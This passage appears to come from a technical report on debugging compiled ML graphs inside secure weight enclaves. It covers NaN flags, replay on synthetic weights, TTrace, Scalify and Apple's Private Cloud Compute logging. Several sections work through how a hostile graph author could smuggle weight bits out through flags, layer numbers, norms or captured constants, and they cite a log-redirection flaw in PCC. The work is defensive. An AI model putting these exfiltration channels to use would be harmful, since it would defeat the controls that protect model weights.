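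PyTorch's ordinary `print` causes a graph break. *Printing and Inspecting Tensors Inside torch.compile* (PyTorch, 2026) introduces tools that avoid this. One is a print operation that stays in the graph and can label its output by process. `debug_grad_log` prints only the norm of each gradient, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. `@leaf_function` hides any Python function from the compiler and raises the same objection as JAX's callbacks.

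The closest match to an enclave's compiled graph is AOTInductor, PyTorch's ahead-of-time compiler. It has a printer that records the tensors going into and out of each kernel, a small program that the GPU runs as one step. PyTorch's *AOTInductor Intermediate Value Debug Printer* (2025) lists these modes:

| Mode | What the printer records | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Saves the tensors to files | Running the faulty kernel on its own |
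| 2 | Prints the tensors' values | Finding where numbers go wrong |
| 3 | Prints kernel names only | Finding the kernel that crashed |

Mode 3 would suit an enclave best. The host prints each kernel's name as the program reaches it, so the last name before a crash points to the kernel that failed. PyTorch advises forcing kernels to launch one at a time, because otherwise an error can surface at a later call that didn't cause it.

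In mode 1, the files can contain weights. PyTorch describes the saved values as the kernel's tensor arguments, and a matrix multiplication has its weight matrix as an argument. For a feed-forward matrix in the 70B model, the printer would save 470 MB before the launch and another 470 MB after it. A filter can restrict the printer to named kernels, but it can't select tensors by whether they hold weights.

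Printing can also change the program being debugged. XLA may merge operations differently when an intermediate value is printed, which can alter numerical results, according to the JAX documentation. The printed value must also be stored in memory, which merging might have avoided. In programs spread over several accelerators, a JAX print can gather the whole value on one of them. For a batch of 500,000 tokens, the expanded feed-forward values of a single layer would take up 500,000 × 28,672 × 2 bytes, or 28.7 GB, so printing them could exhaust that accelerator's memory.

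JAX's automatic NaN detector, `jax_debug_nans`, depends even more heavily on the host. When a compiled function returns a NaN, the detector reruns the function one operation at a time and checks each result on the CPU. This finds the exact operation that produced the NaN, but it requires the Python program, the inputs and the weights to be on the same machine.

### Tracing a NaN with flags that the graph returns

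The method that works with returned tensors alone is to put the check inside the graph. JAX's *The checkify transformation* starts from the fact that HLO has no instruction for raising an error. A program can still calculate whether something went wrong and return the answer with its normal output. For a stack of layers, the code looks like this:

```python
def run(weights, x):
    flags = []
    for w in weights:                     # one entry per layer
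        x = layer(w, x)
        flags.append(~jnp.isfinite(x).all())
    return x, jnp.stack(flags)            # 80 true-or-false values
```

After tracing, the graph contains 80 layers and 80 checks, and it needs no callback or host-side Python.

Suppose the researcher runs the 70B model in float16, a two-byte number format whose largest finite value is 65,504. In layer 31, the feed-forward part multiplies two values of 300. The product, 90,000, exceeds that limit and becomes infinity. The next matrix multiplication spreads the infinity across that token's activation. Layer 32 begins by dividing the activation by its own average size, and infinity divided by infinity is NaN.

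A check for NaN alone would therefore first return "true" at layer 32. The code above checks for any value that isn't finite, so its first "true" is at layer 31. The researcher then submits a second version with a flag after each of the roughly 15 operations in that layer, and the first "true" comes right after the multiplication. The fix is to use bfloat16, another two-byte format with a much larger range, or to scale the values down before multiplying.

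If each submission takes days to review, it may be better to record a flag for every operation from the start. For 80 layers of 15 operations each, that is 1,200 flags, or 150 bytes at one bit per flag. Some will be false alarms, since attention layers, for example, often use minus infinity deliberately to hide tokens. Running the same graph on the proxy model shows which flags are set even when nothing is wrong.

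JAX's `checkify` can add such checks automatically. Alongside the function's usual output, it returns an error value that, according to JAX, represents the first failed check. A typical message gives the operation that produced a NaN and the line of source code, but all 80 layers in the example share the same lines, so a line number wouldn't identify the layer. The automatic floating-point checks look for NaN and division by zero, so they would miss the overflow in layer 31. The author can solve both problems with a hand-written check that includes the layer number in its message.

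`checkify` is more helpful for gradients, where the faulty operation may not appear in the source code. JAX's example is f(x) = x / (1 + √x) at x = 0, where the function's value is 0 and its true derivative is 1. Automatic differentiation multiplies the derivative of √x, which is infinite at zero, by zero and gets NaN. When applied to the gradient function, `checkify` reports that a multiplication produced the NaN, although f contains no multiplication.

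It can also return a separate error for each example in a batch, so a researcher could see which of 1,000 statements caused a failure. But checking every operation slows the program down, and the program keeps running when a check fails. If the researcher forgets to look at the error value, the job appears to have succeeded.

Flags limit how much a hostile graph can leak, but they don't prevent theft. The graph's author could set each flag to one bit of a weight instead of the result of a check. At 150 bytes per job, copying the 140 GB model would take about 930 million jobs.

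### Sorting records by what they contain

When someone has to decide whether to release a record, its content is a better guide than the tool that wrote it.

| Content | Examples | Needs a live host process during the job? | Available if only tensors come back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program structure | Trace logs, graph breaks, recompilation records, HLO text, kernel names, lists of collectives | Only for kernel names and collectives | Compiler records, by compiling outside the enclave |
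| Timings | Compilation times, autotuning results | Yes for run times, no for compilation times | Compilation times only, from a compile outside |
| Summary statistics | Norms, NaN flags, `checkify` errors | Not if the graph returns them | Yes |
| Raw tensor values | Printed tensors, saved kernel arguments, callbacks | Yes, unless the graph returns the tensor | Only as an ordinary output |

These categories assume that the graph's author is not trying to extract weights. A norm usually summarises a large tensor, but the norm of a single number is its absolute value, so a graph that reports the norms of one-entry slices reveals the magnitude of each weight. Run times reveal little about the weights when the sequence of operations is fixed, but a graph can contain a loop whose length depends on a weight. Reviewers need to check both the type of each statistic and the values it is computed from.

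### How weights get into structural records

The least obvious danger is a file that should describe only the program but also contains the model's weights. XLA's snapshot format is a simple example, since OpenXLA describes a snapshot as the program plus its inputs, which engineers sometimes need to reproduce a fault. In an enclave, the inputs include the weights, so a snapshot of the full 70B model would contain all 140 GB. Plain text dumps omit the inputs, and leaving `--xla_dump_hlo_snapshots` off avoids the problem.

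Weights can also become part of the program itself. Compare two JAX functions:

```python
bad  = jax.jit(lambda x: x @ W)       # W comes from outside the function
good = jax.jit(lambda W, x: x @ W)    # W is an input
```

The program compiled from `good` takes a matrix of a given shape as an input and doesn't contain its values. In `bad`, JAX treats `W` as a constant and can copy its values into the program, so saved programs and compiler caches may contain the matrix. JAX's *Warn on excessive captured constants* calls accidental capture of constants, such as model weights, one of the most common reasons for slow compilation. *Performance*, in the documentation for the astronomy simulator coronagraphoto, reports a program that captured 4.46 GB of arrays this way. Passing the arrays as inputs fixed the problem.

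JAX now warns about captured constants, but JAX's *Configuration Options* lists a default threshold of 2 GB in total. The three feed-forward matrices from one layer of the 70B model take up 1.4 GB, so capturing all of them would not trigger a warning. Enclave operators could set `JAX_CAPTURED_CONSTANTS_WARN_BYTES` to a few kilobytes and have Python treat the warning as an error. Setting `JAX_CAPTURED_CONSTANTS_REPORT_FRAMES` to -1 adds the lines of code where each capture happened.

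A different JAX setting, `JAX_USE_SIMPLIFIED_JAXPR_CONSTANTS`, changes how the compiler handles these arrays and keeps them out of the saved executable. The setting was not yet the default as of April 2026, according to JAX's *Handling of closed-over constants*.

The real weights are at risk only if someone traces or compiles the program where they are loaded, such as when the developer's staff prepare a model for researchers to call. A researcher outside the enclave would capture proxy or synthetic weights instead. That leaks nothing, but if the synthetic matrix has the right shape, the graph runs in the enclave without an error and returns an answer based partly on random numbers.

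Once weights are constants, the compiler can also do arithmetic with them in advance (constant folding). If a program multiplies a constant weight matrix by a constant vector, the compiler may store only the product. If that vector is the single-1 input from the NDIF example, the product is one column of the matrix. TensorFlow's *Don't constant-fold large dots and convs* restricted folding for large multiplications in XLA because folding them slowed compilation, so the restriction does not guarantee secrecy. Passing the weights as inputs prevents folding because the compiler then doesn't have their values.

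MLIR, a compiler toolkit that JAX also uses, has an option that replaces any constant above a chosen length with a placeholder when printing a program. In LLVM's *pretty-attributes.mlir*, which tests the option with a limit of two, the placeholder replaces a constant of three numbers, while a constant of two numbers is still printed. The option affects only the printed text. A program saved to run later still needs its constants.

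Ordinary log messages can also contain values. In AWS Neuron's example of a recompilation warning, the failed guard includes the text `layer_idx == 7` because PyTorch treated that integer as fixed. A layer number is harmless, but a learned scaling factor stored as a plain Python number could appear the same way. Guards on tensors check properties such as shape and data type, so keeping every learned value in a tensor avoids this leak.

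Error messages are riskier because whoever writes them chooses what they include. JAX lets a `checkify` message include run-time values, so a check that reports "scale must be positive, got" followed by the scale tensor prints weights if the scale is a weight. PyTorch shortens long tensors when it prints them, but a tensor of 19 × 4,096 values in AWS Neuron's log still shows 36 of them. An enclave could accept only messages with fixed text. The researcher's machine would keep the list of messages, and the job would return only a number that identifies one of them.

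## Replaying a failed graph on synthetic weights

An error number or a NaN flag can show where a graph failed, but testing a fix means running the graph again. If every run in the enclave needs a review, it is much quicker to reproduce the failure on an unprotected machine. Compiler developers face a similar problem when a user reports a bug in a model they don't have. They have built tools that package a failing graph with either random tensors or the real ones, so that someone else can run it. The choice of tensors is critical for an enclave because the weights are among the graph's inputs, so a package with the real tensors would contain them.

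### PyTorch's reproduction scripts

When `torch.compile` fails, PyTorch can write a reproduction script, a short Python program that contains the failing graph, the compiler's settings, the software and GPU versions, and a line to recreate each input. The only input in an example from *PyTorch 2.0 Troubleshooting (old)* (Lazos, 2025) is a 200 × 200 array of random numbers.

Random data doesn't always reproduce the failure. PyTorch's tool for debugging compiled graphs that run but give inaccurate results used to fill every script with random data. According to the developer post *Major updates to the after AOT accuracy minifier!*, which gives no figures, this often made the bug disappear, so the tool now saves the real inputs by default. Yang made this change in *Add support for serializing real tensor data in after aot minifier*. The script looks for the saved tensors in a separate folder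 and generates random data if the folder is missing.

A setting called the repro level controls what PyTorch saves. PyTorch's source code for version 2.6 handles the levels as follows when the tool works on the graph just before final compilation:

| Repro level | When PyTorch writes the script | What it saves about the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | After a compiler error or a crash | Shapes, memory layout and number types |
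| 3 | Before every run, in case the process crashes | Real values |
| 4 | When the compiled graph's results are inaccurate | Real values |

By this stage PyTorch has turned every parameter into an input of the graph, so "real values" includes the weights. A level 4 script for a graph of the whole 70B model would come with a 140 GB folder. At level 3, PyTorch would write that folder even if the job succeeded.

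Deleting the folder removes most of the danger, but the script still contains a 160-bit hash of each saved tensor's values. The hash of a large matrix can't be turned back into the matrix, although it could confirm a guess that the matrix matches one in a published model. If a tensor holds a single two-byte number, anyone who can compute the hash could find the number by trying all 65,536 possible values. PyTorch also writes constants of up to four values into the script in full. An enclave could use levels 1 and 2 to avoid the hashes, but would still need to remove the small constants.

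AOTInductor, the ahead-of-time compiler, has a separate minifier. PyTorch's *AOTInductor Minifier* (2025) describes a script that loads `exported_program.pt2`, which holds the program given to the compiler. An exported program normally contains the model's parameters as well as its graph, so an operator should treat this file as a copy of the weights unless someone exported it with synthetic ones.

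### Shrinking the graph

A graph for a large model can have thousands of operations, and usually only a few of them matter to a given bug. A minifier removes operations, checks whether the smaller graph still fails, and keeps the removal if it does. In the example from Lazos, the program has five linear layers and an invented operation that always breaks the compiler. The minifier reduces it to a graph with only that operation.

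The log output in an older PyTorch guide shows two of the minifier's strategies. "Remove suffix" cuts operations from the end of the graph. Delta debugging removes blocks from anywhere in the graph, starting with large blocks and moving to smaller ones. If one operation among 1,200 causes the failure, repeated halving can find it in about 11 tests. Each test normally starts a new process, which takes about ten seconds.

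When the minifier cuts operations from the beginning of a graph, the values they would have produced become inputs to the remaining graph. On a real model, those inputs are activations, so a minified script with real data can be a small activation dump even if it contains only one operation.

Running a minifier inside the enclave would also conflict with the SL5 draft's rule that only signed code may run there, since the tool creates and runs dozens of unreviewed graphs. This isn't a problem outside the enclave, on synthetic weights, where the main risk is that the minifier isolates a different failure from the one being debugged. PyTorch's accuracy minifier often did this, so it now shrinks a graph only if the compiled version is measurably less accurate than a run in 64-bit arithmetic.

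### Replay in XLA and IREE

According to OpenXLA, XLA's replay tool, `run_hlo_module`, fills a plain program dump with fake data but runs a snapshot on the real inputs saved in it. The flag `--force_fake_data` makes the tool ignore a snapshot's data, but the weights are still in the file. By default, the tool also runs the program on a slow reference interpreter and compares the results. For programs split across several machines, OpenXLA's *Multi-Host HLO Runner* can replay the dump from before or after optimisation. If a program fails only when replayed from the pre-optimisation dump, the optimiser is the likely cause.

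OpenXLA's *HLO Isolation User Guide* describes a tool that splits a program into parts, runs each part on two platforms, such as a GPU and the interpreter, and compares the outputs. The comparison uses fixed error limits, by default 0.01 absolute and 10% relative. When a part fails, the tool writes that part's program text, the expected output, the actual output and a summary of the mismatches to disk. With real inputs, both output files contain activations, or weights if the part only transposes a weight matrix or changes its number type. Programmers can supply their own function for generating the fake inputs, so a researcher could use synthetic weights that are more realistic than random numbers.

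A safer file format would leave the weights out from the start. *Device replay*, from the documentation for IREE, another machine learning compiler, describes a recording of the work a program sends to its accelerator. The recording can refer to external files for large, stable inputs such as parameter archives, so a researcher could supply an archive of synthetic weights instead. But the recording includes data that the host writes to the accelerator, so weights loaded that way could still end up in it.

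### Failures that depend on values

Whether a replay on synthetic weights helps depends mostly on whether the failure depends on the numbers in the tensors.

| Failure | Should it recur on synthetic weights? |
|---|---|
| Shape or type mismatch | Yes, if the shapes and types are the same |
| Compiler crash | Yes, with the same compiler version, settings and target hardware |
| Memory exhaustion | Usually, with the same batch size and division across accelerators |
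| Overflow or NaN | Only if the synthetic activations get as large as the real ones |
| Too many tokens for one expert | Only if the synthetic router is as uneven as the real one |
| Slow divergence in training | If a code error causes it, but perhaps not if the weights do |

The researcher doesn't need realistic numbers for the first two rows. Diagnosing a memory failure may not require a replay, because XLA's dumps include a buffer-assignment file that shows how the compiler plans to use memory.

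Overflow is harder to reproduce with synthetic weights. In the example from the previous section, layer 31 multiplied two values of 300, and the product exceeded float16's limit of 65,504. Suppose the researcher draws synthetic weights from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1/√8,192, or about 0.011, a typical scale for an untrained model. If the layer's inputs have an average size of 1, so do the values it multiplies. A value of 300 would then be 300 standard deviations from the mean, so the replay would never overflow.

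Larger random weights produce false alarms instead. PyTorch fills missing parameters with random numbers with a standard deviation of 1. With 8,192 inputs, each output then has a standard deviation of √8,192, or about 90. The feed-forward part multiplies 28,672 pairs of these outputs for every token, and on average about one product per token would exceed 65,504. The replay would overflow in the first layer regardless of what had gone wrong in layer 31, and a minifier could spend all its time on that overflow.

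Random synthetic weights lack the alignment with particular inputs that training produces. A matrix multiplication gives a large output when the input points in nearly the same direction as one of the matrix's weight vectors. Independent random vectors with thousands of entries are almost always close to perpendicular, so random weights rarely produce the few extreme activations that a trained model can have.

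Expert routing fails for a similar reason. In a mixture-of-experts model such as Mixtral 8x7B, each layer has eight feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to two of them. For 1,000 tokens, a balanced router sends about 250 to each expert. If it assigned tokens at random, the standard deviation would be about 14, so a buffer for 320 tokens per expert would almost never fill. But if the real router sends 40% of the tokens in a specialised text to one expert, that expert receives 400, and the program crashes or drops tokens. PyTorch's fallback can cause the opposite problem, because it fills missing integer constants of more than four values with zeros. If a graph stored its expert assignments in such a constant, every token would go to expert 0.

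Slow divergence can come from the code or from the weights. A wrong scaling factor in the code affects every training step on any weights, although the effect may take thousands of steps to appear in the loss. Instability that builds up in one set of weights may never appear in a run that starts from different ones. The corruption that engineers traced to 32 parameters in a 2-trillion-parameter model was of this second type, so a replay on clean synthetic weights would not have reproduced it.

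### Fitting synthetic weights to measurements

A researcher can make a replay more realistic by measuring the real model and adjusting the synthetic weights to match. For the overflow, the researcher could run a graph in bfloat16 that returns the largest absolute value after each of the 1,200 operations, for a total output of 2.4 kB. These numbers would show that layer 31 multiplies values of about 300.

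The researcher can then build those values into the synthetic model. Let u be the synthetic input to layer 31's feed-forward part, and let w be the random weights for one output. Replacing w with

w′ = w + ((300 − w·u) / (u·u)) u

makes the output w′·u exactly 300. Doing the same for the other factor produces the overflow, using none of the real weights. The researcher can now test whether scaling the values down fixes it. For a mixture-of-experts model, the measurement would be the number of tokens each expert receives, and the researcher would adjust the synthetic router until its counts matched. With 32 layers of eight experts and four bytes per count, that takes 1,024 bytes.

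This kind of fitting reproduces only what somebody measured, so it could miss a second overflow that depends on an unusual combination of inputs. More detailed measurements would help, but they are also debug output from the real weights and would reveal more about them.

For an 8,192 × 28,672 feed-forward matrix, W, the amount of data released grows quickly as the statistics become more detailed. The overall standard deviation is one number. The norms of the weights for each of the 28,672 outputs take up 57 kB, about 0.01% of the matrix's 470 MB. The researcher might also want the synthetic matrix to give every input the same output norm as the real one does, which requires the 8,192 × 8,192 matrix WWᵀ. Because WWᵀ is symmetric, it can be stored in about 67 MB. But it determines W up to a rotation or reflection of its outputs, which is a large part of what a thief would need. An operator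 should therefore approve each statistic for a particular bug and count it against the outbound limit, instead of releasing a detailed statistical profile of the model for general use.

### TTrace: comparing a program with a trusted version

A replay can run without crashing and still give wrong results. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for distributed training, where a mistake in how GPUs share the work can produce plausible but incorrect output. It compares the distributed program, called the candidate, with a simpler reference program that trains the same model on one device.

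The two programs never agree exactly. Computers round after each operation, and splitting a sum across GPUs changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. TTrace measures the size of this effect before looking for bugs. It runs the reference twice, the second time with small random changes to the input, about as large as the rounding error of the number format. For each intermediate tensor, with A from the first run and B from the second, it calculates

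relative error = ‖A − B‖ / ‖A‖,

where ‖A‖ is the norm of A. The result shows how much the model amplifies rounding errors by that point, and TTrace uses it to set the threshold for that tensor.

TTrace then runs one training step in each program, with the same starting weights and data. It collects the inputs and outputs of each module (a layer or part of a layer), the gradients, and the updated weights. The candidate splits these tensors across several GPUs, and TTrace reassembles them using short annotations in which the user describes the split. If copies that should be identical differ between GPUs, TTrace reports a bug. Otherwise, it compares the complete tensor with the reference and reports any difference above the threshold.

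An early mistake can affect every later layer, so the list of differences may be long. To find the source, TTrace replaces every module's input with a generated tensor that is the same in both programs. An error in one module then can't reach the next, so only the faulty module still differs.

Jiang and colleagues tested TTrace on Megatron-LM, a widely used NVIDIA training framework, and on NVIDIA's TransformerEngine library. They reproduced 11 known silent bugs, and TTrace detected all of them. It then found three new bugs when they tested combinations of parallel training methods. NVIDIA confirmed all three and had fixed two by the time the paper came out.

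| Type of bug | Number | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong computation | 8 | Wrong embedding mask; wrong tensor used when recomputing activations (two bugs); wrong loss scaling (two bugs); model divided wrongly into stages; wrong attention gradients; wrong normalisation gradients |
| Wrong communication | 4 | Shared embedding weights drifting apart; wrong group of GPUs; parameters not updating; wrong gradients when communication overlaps with computation |
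| Missing communication | 2 | Router weights not synchronised; normalisation weights not synchronised |

The embedding bug shows how much time this can save. Each GPU held part of the table that turns tokens into vectors, and a wrong mask made the GPUs select the wrong entries. The training loss took about 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to differ from the reference by 3%. TTrace found the bug in 54 seconds. Adding TTrace to a training program took fewer than ten lines of code, apart from the annotations.

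In the examples that Jiang and colleagues plotted, the differences in a correct program were about as large as bfloat16's rounding error, which is under 1%. Bugs caused differences around 100 times larger. The thresholds also worked with 8-bit training, where rounding is coarser.

TTrace suits synthetic weights because its tests start from randomly initialised models. A researcher could run the whole procedure outside the enclave and catch errors in the distributed code before submitting it. However, the proof that rounding errors stay small assumes freshly initialised weights, and trained weights may amplify them more. A correct program running on the real weights could then exceed a threshold measured on synthetic ones and be wrongly flagged as buggy. The reference also has to fit on one device, and the 140 GB example model may be too large. Jiang and colleagues suggest moving some of the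 work to the CPU, or using a parallel method that has already passed its own tests.

### Returning only the first layer that differs

When a program works on synthetic weights but fails on the real ones, the comparison has to take place inside the enclave. Unmodified, TTrace would be a poor choice, because it writes its collected tensors to disk and these include the model's weights. But the researcher only needs to know where the two programs first disagree. A graph can do the whole comparison and return a single number:

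```python
def size(t):
    return jnp.sqrt(jnp.sum(jnp.square(t.astype(jnp.float32))))

def first_difference(weights, x, dx):
    ref  = reference(weights, x)        # outputs of 80 layers
    near = reference(weights, x + dx)   # same program, input changed slightly
    cand = candidate(weights, x)
    ok = [size(c - r) <= 5 * size(n - r)
          for r, n, c in zip(ref, near, cand)]
    bad = ~jnp.stack(ok)
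    return jnp.where(bad.any(), jnp.argmax(bad) + 1, 0)
```

The result is 0 if all 80 layers agree, and otherwise the number of the first layer that differs. The second run of the reference measures the threshold on the real weights, so it doesn't matter if those weights amplify rounding errors more than synthetic ones would. The factor of 5 is an arbitrary safety margin. Any comparison with NaN gives "false", so the code tests whether the difference is small enough rather than whether it is too large. A layer full of NaN therefore counts as different.

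If the answer is layer 31, the researcher can submit a second version that compares the operations within that layer, or return to the synthetic model and work on that layer alone.

The function has 81 possible results, so each job can reveal at most 6.3 bits. As with NaN flags, a hostile author could make the results encode weights, but copying the 140 GB model this way would take about 177 billion jobs.

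This version compares two programs inside one compiled graph, so it is better at finding mistakes in the candidate's code than faults in the compiler. A compiler fault could affect both programs, and the compiler may merge operations that they share. To find such a fault, the enclave would have to compile the programs separately. *Major updates to the after AOT accuracy minifier!* introduces a similar check, PyTorch's `analyze` command, which runs the compiled graph alongside an uncompiled version and a 64-bit version and reports where they diverge. Because compilation merges operations, the command can compare only about one intermediate value for every ten operations. An enclave could run it and release only the name of the first value that differs.

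### Checking a distributed graph without weights

Engineers can find some errors from the graphs alone, without real or synthetic weights. *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zulkifli, Zhou et al., 2025) presents Scalify, a tool that tries to prove that a distributed graph computes the same function as a single-device graph.

Suppose two devices split the multiplication of (1, 2) by the column (3, 4). The first calculates 1 × 3 = 3 and the second 2 × 4 = 8. An all-reduce then adds the devices' results to give the right answer, 11. Scalify reaches the same conclusion without the numbers, by applying rules. One rule is that splitting a multiplication this way leaves each device with a partial sum, and another is that an all-reduce turns partial sums into the full result. If the program omits the all-reduce, the next operation receives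 a partial sum where the single-device graph has the full result, and Scalify reports the line of code.

The tool applies many such rules and groups the expressions they prove equal, a technique called equality saturation. If the outputs of both graphs end up in the same group, the graphs are equivalent. To keep this manageable, Scalify works through the model layer by layer and reuses its result for layers with the same structure.

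Scalify can also find errors that a check with fake tensors would miss. In one of Amazon's frameworks, a reshape operation mixed up the order of the prompts and the tokens within them. The output had the expected shape, but its values were in the wrong places. Scalify detected the error because it tracks how each operation rearranges a tensor.

Zulkifli and colleagues recreated 19 known bugs from several frameworks, and Scalify found 17 of them. It identified the faulty instruction for ten, but only the function or data structure involved for the other seven. The two it missed arose outside graph compilation. Scalify also found five new bugs in Amazon's frameworks. It checked Llama 3.1 70B in 1 minute and 40 seconds on a six-core processor with 16 GB of memory, and the 405B model in 2 minutes and 37 seconds. Zulkifli and colleagues report that TrainVerify, an earlier tool that turns graphs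 into formulas for a logic solver, takes days on the 405B model.

If the job still gives bad results after a successful proof, the remaining possible causes are rounding, hardware and errors outside the graph. A failed proof is weaker evidence, because Scalify may fail to verify a correct graph if it lacks a rule for some rearrangement. The prototype also doesn't yet support several methods of splitting a model, including pipeline parallelism, and the tests covered only inference graphs. Scalify assumes that the single-device graph is right, so if the researcher's code reads layer 39 instead of layer 40, both graphs will contain the mistake and the proof will succeed.

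Equivalence proofs could also help reviewers check graphs for an enclave. A distributed graph contains many communication and rearrangement steps, where an author could hide an operation that copies weights. If a verifier proves that all the distributed graph's outputs match those of a short single-device graph, reviewers can focus on the short one. They would still have to trust the verifier's rules, which for Scalify are about 6,500 lines of hand-written code, and confirm that the enclave runs the graph they approved.

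## Apple's Private Cloud Compute: servers with no shell and no debugger

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) servers handle Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. Apple built them so that its own staff can't log in to a server, or node, even during an outage. With most of the debugging tools described so far, somebody can still log in to the machine as a last resort.

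A user's device encrypts each request so that only a small group of nodes can read it. Before sending anything, the device checks each node's attestation, a cryptographically signed statement of which software the node is running. A node then decrypts the request, runs a language model on it, returns the answer and deletes the data.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which introduced the system in 2024, identifies debugging as one way users' data could leak. An administrator who backs up a failing server could copy the data by accident. A load balancer, which distributes requests among servers, could log thousands of them during troubleshooting. Criminals also try to steal administrators' credentials to get the same access. Apple therefore requires that nodes have no interface that would let staff bypass the privacy protections, and no way to add one while a node is running.

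### What Apple removed

Apple built the nodes' operating system from parts of iOS and macOS, and left out remote shells, interactive debuggers and general-purpose logging. Nodes also can't enable Developer Mode, the setting that lets programmers run and debug unfinished software on an Apple device. Engineers therefore can't use most of their usual debugging methods on a node.

| Usual step | Why it fails on a PCC node |
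|---|---|
| Log in and look around | There is no remote shell |
| Attach a debugger to a stuck process | The node has no debugging tools |
| Install a diagnostic program | Only code on a signed list can run, and the list can't change while the node is running |
| Add a print statement and restart | The new version needs Apple's signature and an entry in a public log |
| Read the disk after a reboot | When its security chip reboots, the node loses the keys to its data volume |

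The property in the last row makes hangs and crashes especially hard to debug. Engineers usually reboot a stuck server, but here a reboot also destroys the evidence, so any data they need has to leave the node first.

The signing rule also prevents a node from compiling new code. A weight enclave that followed this rule couldn't compile researchers' graphs on the nodes that hold the weights. Compiling a graph doesn't require the weights, so the operator would do it on a separate machine and sign the result.

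### Log fields approved in advance

A general-purpose log accepts any text from any part of a program. If an engineer writes a line that logs "failed on" followed by the request, every failure puts a user's data in the log. On PCC, Apple allows only logs and metrics with a fixed structure that its engineers have specified in advance and that have passed an audit. A program called `splunkloggingd` filters the log messages that leave a node. Apple released the program's source code and that of other components in *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*.

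For a weight enclave, a record in this style might look like this:

```
event:        job_failed
error_code:   one of 200 fixed codes
stage:        load, run or return
first_bad:    layer number, 0 to 80
peak_memory:  whole gigabytes
```

A filter can automatically reject a record with an extra field, an unknown code or an invalid layer number such as 93, but it can't check whether a permitted value is accurate. Apple describes `splunkloggingd` as a protection against accidental disclosure, which is reasonable when its own engineers write the code that fills in the fields. In an enclave, the host software could fill in the error code, the stage and the memory use, but the layer number has to come from the graph, and a hostile graph author could use it to encode something else.

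The enclave's compiler could reduce this risk by adding the layer check itself after the researcher submits the graph. The researcher then couldn't replace the check with part of a weight, but could still write a graph that overflows in layer 31 if a certain weight is positive and in layer 32 if it is negative. So the operator would have to count even this small field against the outbound limit.

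Apple says several independent layers of review help keep user data out of PCC's logs and metrics, but its announcement doesn't describe what each layer checks. Changing the code that writes or filters log messages requires a new signed release. Apple records a fingerprint of every release in a public log, where nobody can remove entries unnoticed, and promises to publish the software within 90 days. Outsiders can therefore discover that a release logs something new, but possibly only after nodes have started using it.

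Crash reports are harder to fit into this scheme because they often include part of the program's memory. Neither of Apple's 2024 posts discusses them separately, but an ordinary memory dump would violate both the rule against keeping user data for debugging and the rule that only predefined records may leave the server.

An enclave needs the same restriction. A full dump from an accelerator with 80 GB of memory could hold more than half of the 140 GB example model. A list of the functions active at the time of the crash would be much safer. If the host recorded 64 functions as eight-byte positions in the program, the list would take up 512 bytes, and an engineer with a copy of the same release could look up each function.

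### Finding faults on a copy

Engineers who can't inspect a live node can run its software on another machine that holds no secrets. Apple's Virtual Research Environment lets outside security researchers run a chosen release of the node software in a virtual machine, on a Mac with at least 16 GB of memory. Apple adapted the kernel and boot process for the virtual machine, but the other programs are the same as on a real node. Researchers can modify and debug these programs, and send requests to demonstration models.

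The environment also lets researchers provoke faults. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' published documents, recorded "shadow tunneling" as a topic in a revised version of Apple's security guide. In shadow tunneling, a researcher replaces an application on the virtual node with a stand-in that the researcher controls. The stand-in could, for example, return a malformed answer or none at all, to show how the rest of the node responds.

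This resembles replay on synthetic weights, because the same program runs with harmless data in place of the secret data. The demonstration models are probably closer to proxy models, though. A model that runs on a 16 GB Mac presumably has smaller dimensions than the one in Apple's data centres, so it might not reproduce a memory failure that synthetic weights of the right shapes would. The virtual machine also reaches the Mac's graphics processor through an extra layer of software, which could hide a fault in a real node's hardware.

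In June 2026, Apple began extending PCC to Google Cloud, on servers with NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* keeps the ban on privileged access and applies it to every layer from firmware to applications. Apple planned to phase in the full protections during a summer preview, and promised security researchers access to live nodes in a research mode.

Real servers can reveal GPU faults that don't appear in a virtual machine. An enclave operator could set aside a few servers identical to those in the enclave and load them only with synthetic weights. Researchers could use ordinary debuggers there.

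### A flaw that redirected the logs

Logs can be sent to the wrong place even when their contents are restricted. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), by the security company Sentry, reports that one of its researchers found a flaw in PCC that let an attacker redirect logs. Apple paid the researcher $150,000, the maximum it had advertised for attacks that expose sensitive information about users from a privileged network position.

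The researcher worked entirely in the Virtual Research Environment. According to Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes*, the flaw let an attacker plant a settings file for `splunkloggingd` while a node was starting up. The service then sent its logs to an outside server. In tests, the logs contained request identifiers, the names of the requesting apps, response times and token counts, which reveal a prompt's length. Comments in Apple's source code reportedly marked some of this information as unsuitable for public logs. MITRE's vulnerability record, *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), lists PCC release 5E290.3 as the fix.

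The exposed values that Cyber Security News lists don't include the text of prompts or answers. With a general-purpose log, the same attack might have exposed both, so restricting the log's fields probably limited the damage.

The attestation would not have revealed the attack, because it covered the installed programs but not the settings file. A node with redirected logs could therefore look identical to a clean one. An enclave's attestation should cover every setting that affects debug output, including the list of permitted fields, the log destination and any switch that turns on extra detail. Otherwise, someone could change what leaves the enclave without changing any signed code.

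Published source code also has limits as evidence. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, point out that outsiders can't rebuild PCC's programs from source and confirm that they match the ones Apple runs. Each request to PCC contains a token that shows the device is eligible to use it. The published code checks the token's signature, but the service still answered when they overwrote the signature with zeros. Their test didn't involve the log filter, but it shows why reading the filter's source isn't enough to know how a live node behaves.

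Apple also commissions audits. In June 2026, the accounting firm EY concluded that Apple's controls on provisioning, the process of checking servers and issuing their certificates, had been effective from May 2025 to April 2026. The audit didn't test PCC's log filter or debugging restrictions.

### Debug modes in confidential-computing hardware

Apple removed debugging tools from its servers' software, but confidential-computing hardware can also block them in the chip. This hardware creates a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, whose memory even the operating system's kernel cannot access (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, *Confidential Inference Systems*, 2025). It also disables breakpoints, traces and counters inside that area. AI accelerators need the same restrictions, because an attacker could use their memory dumps and performance counters to get around the protection.

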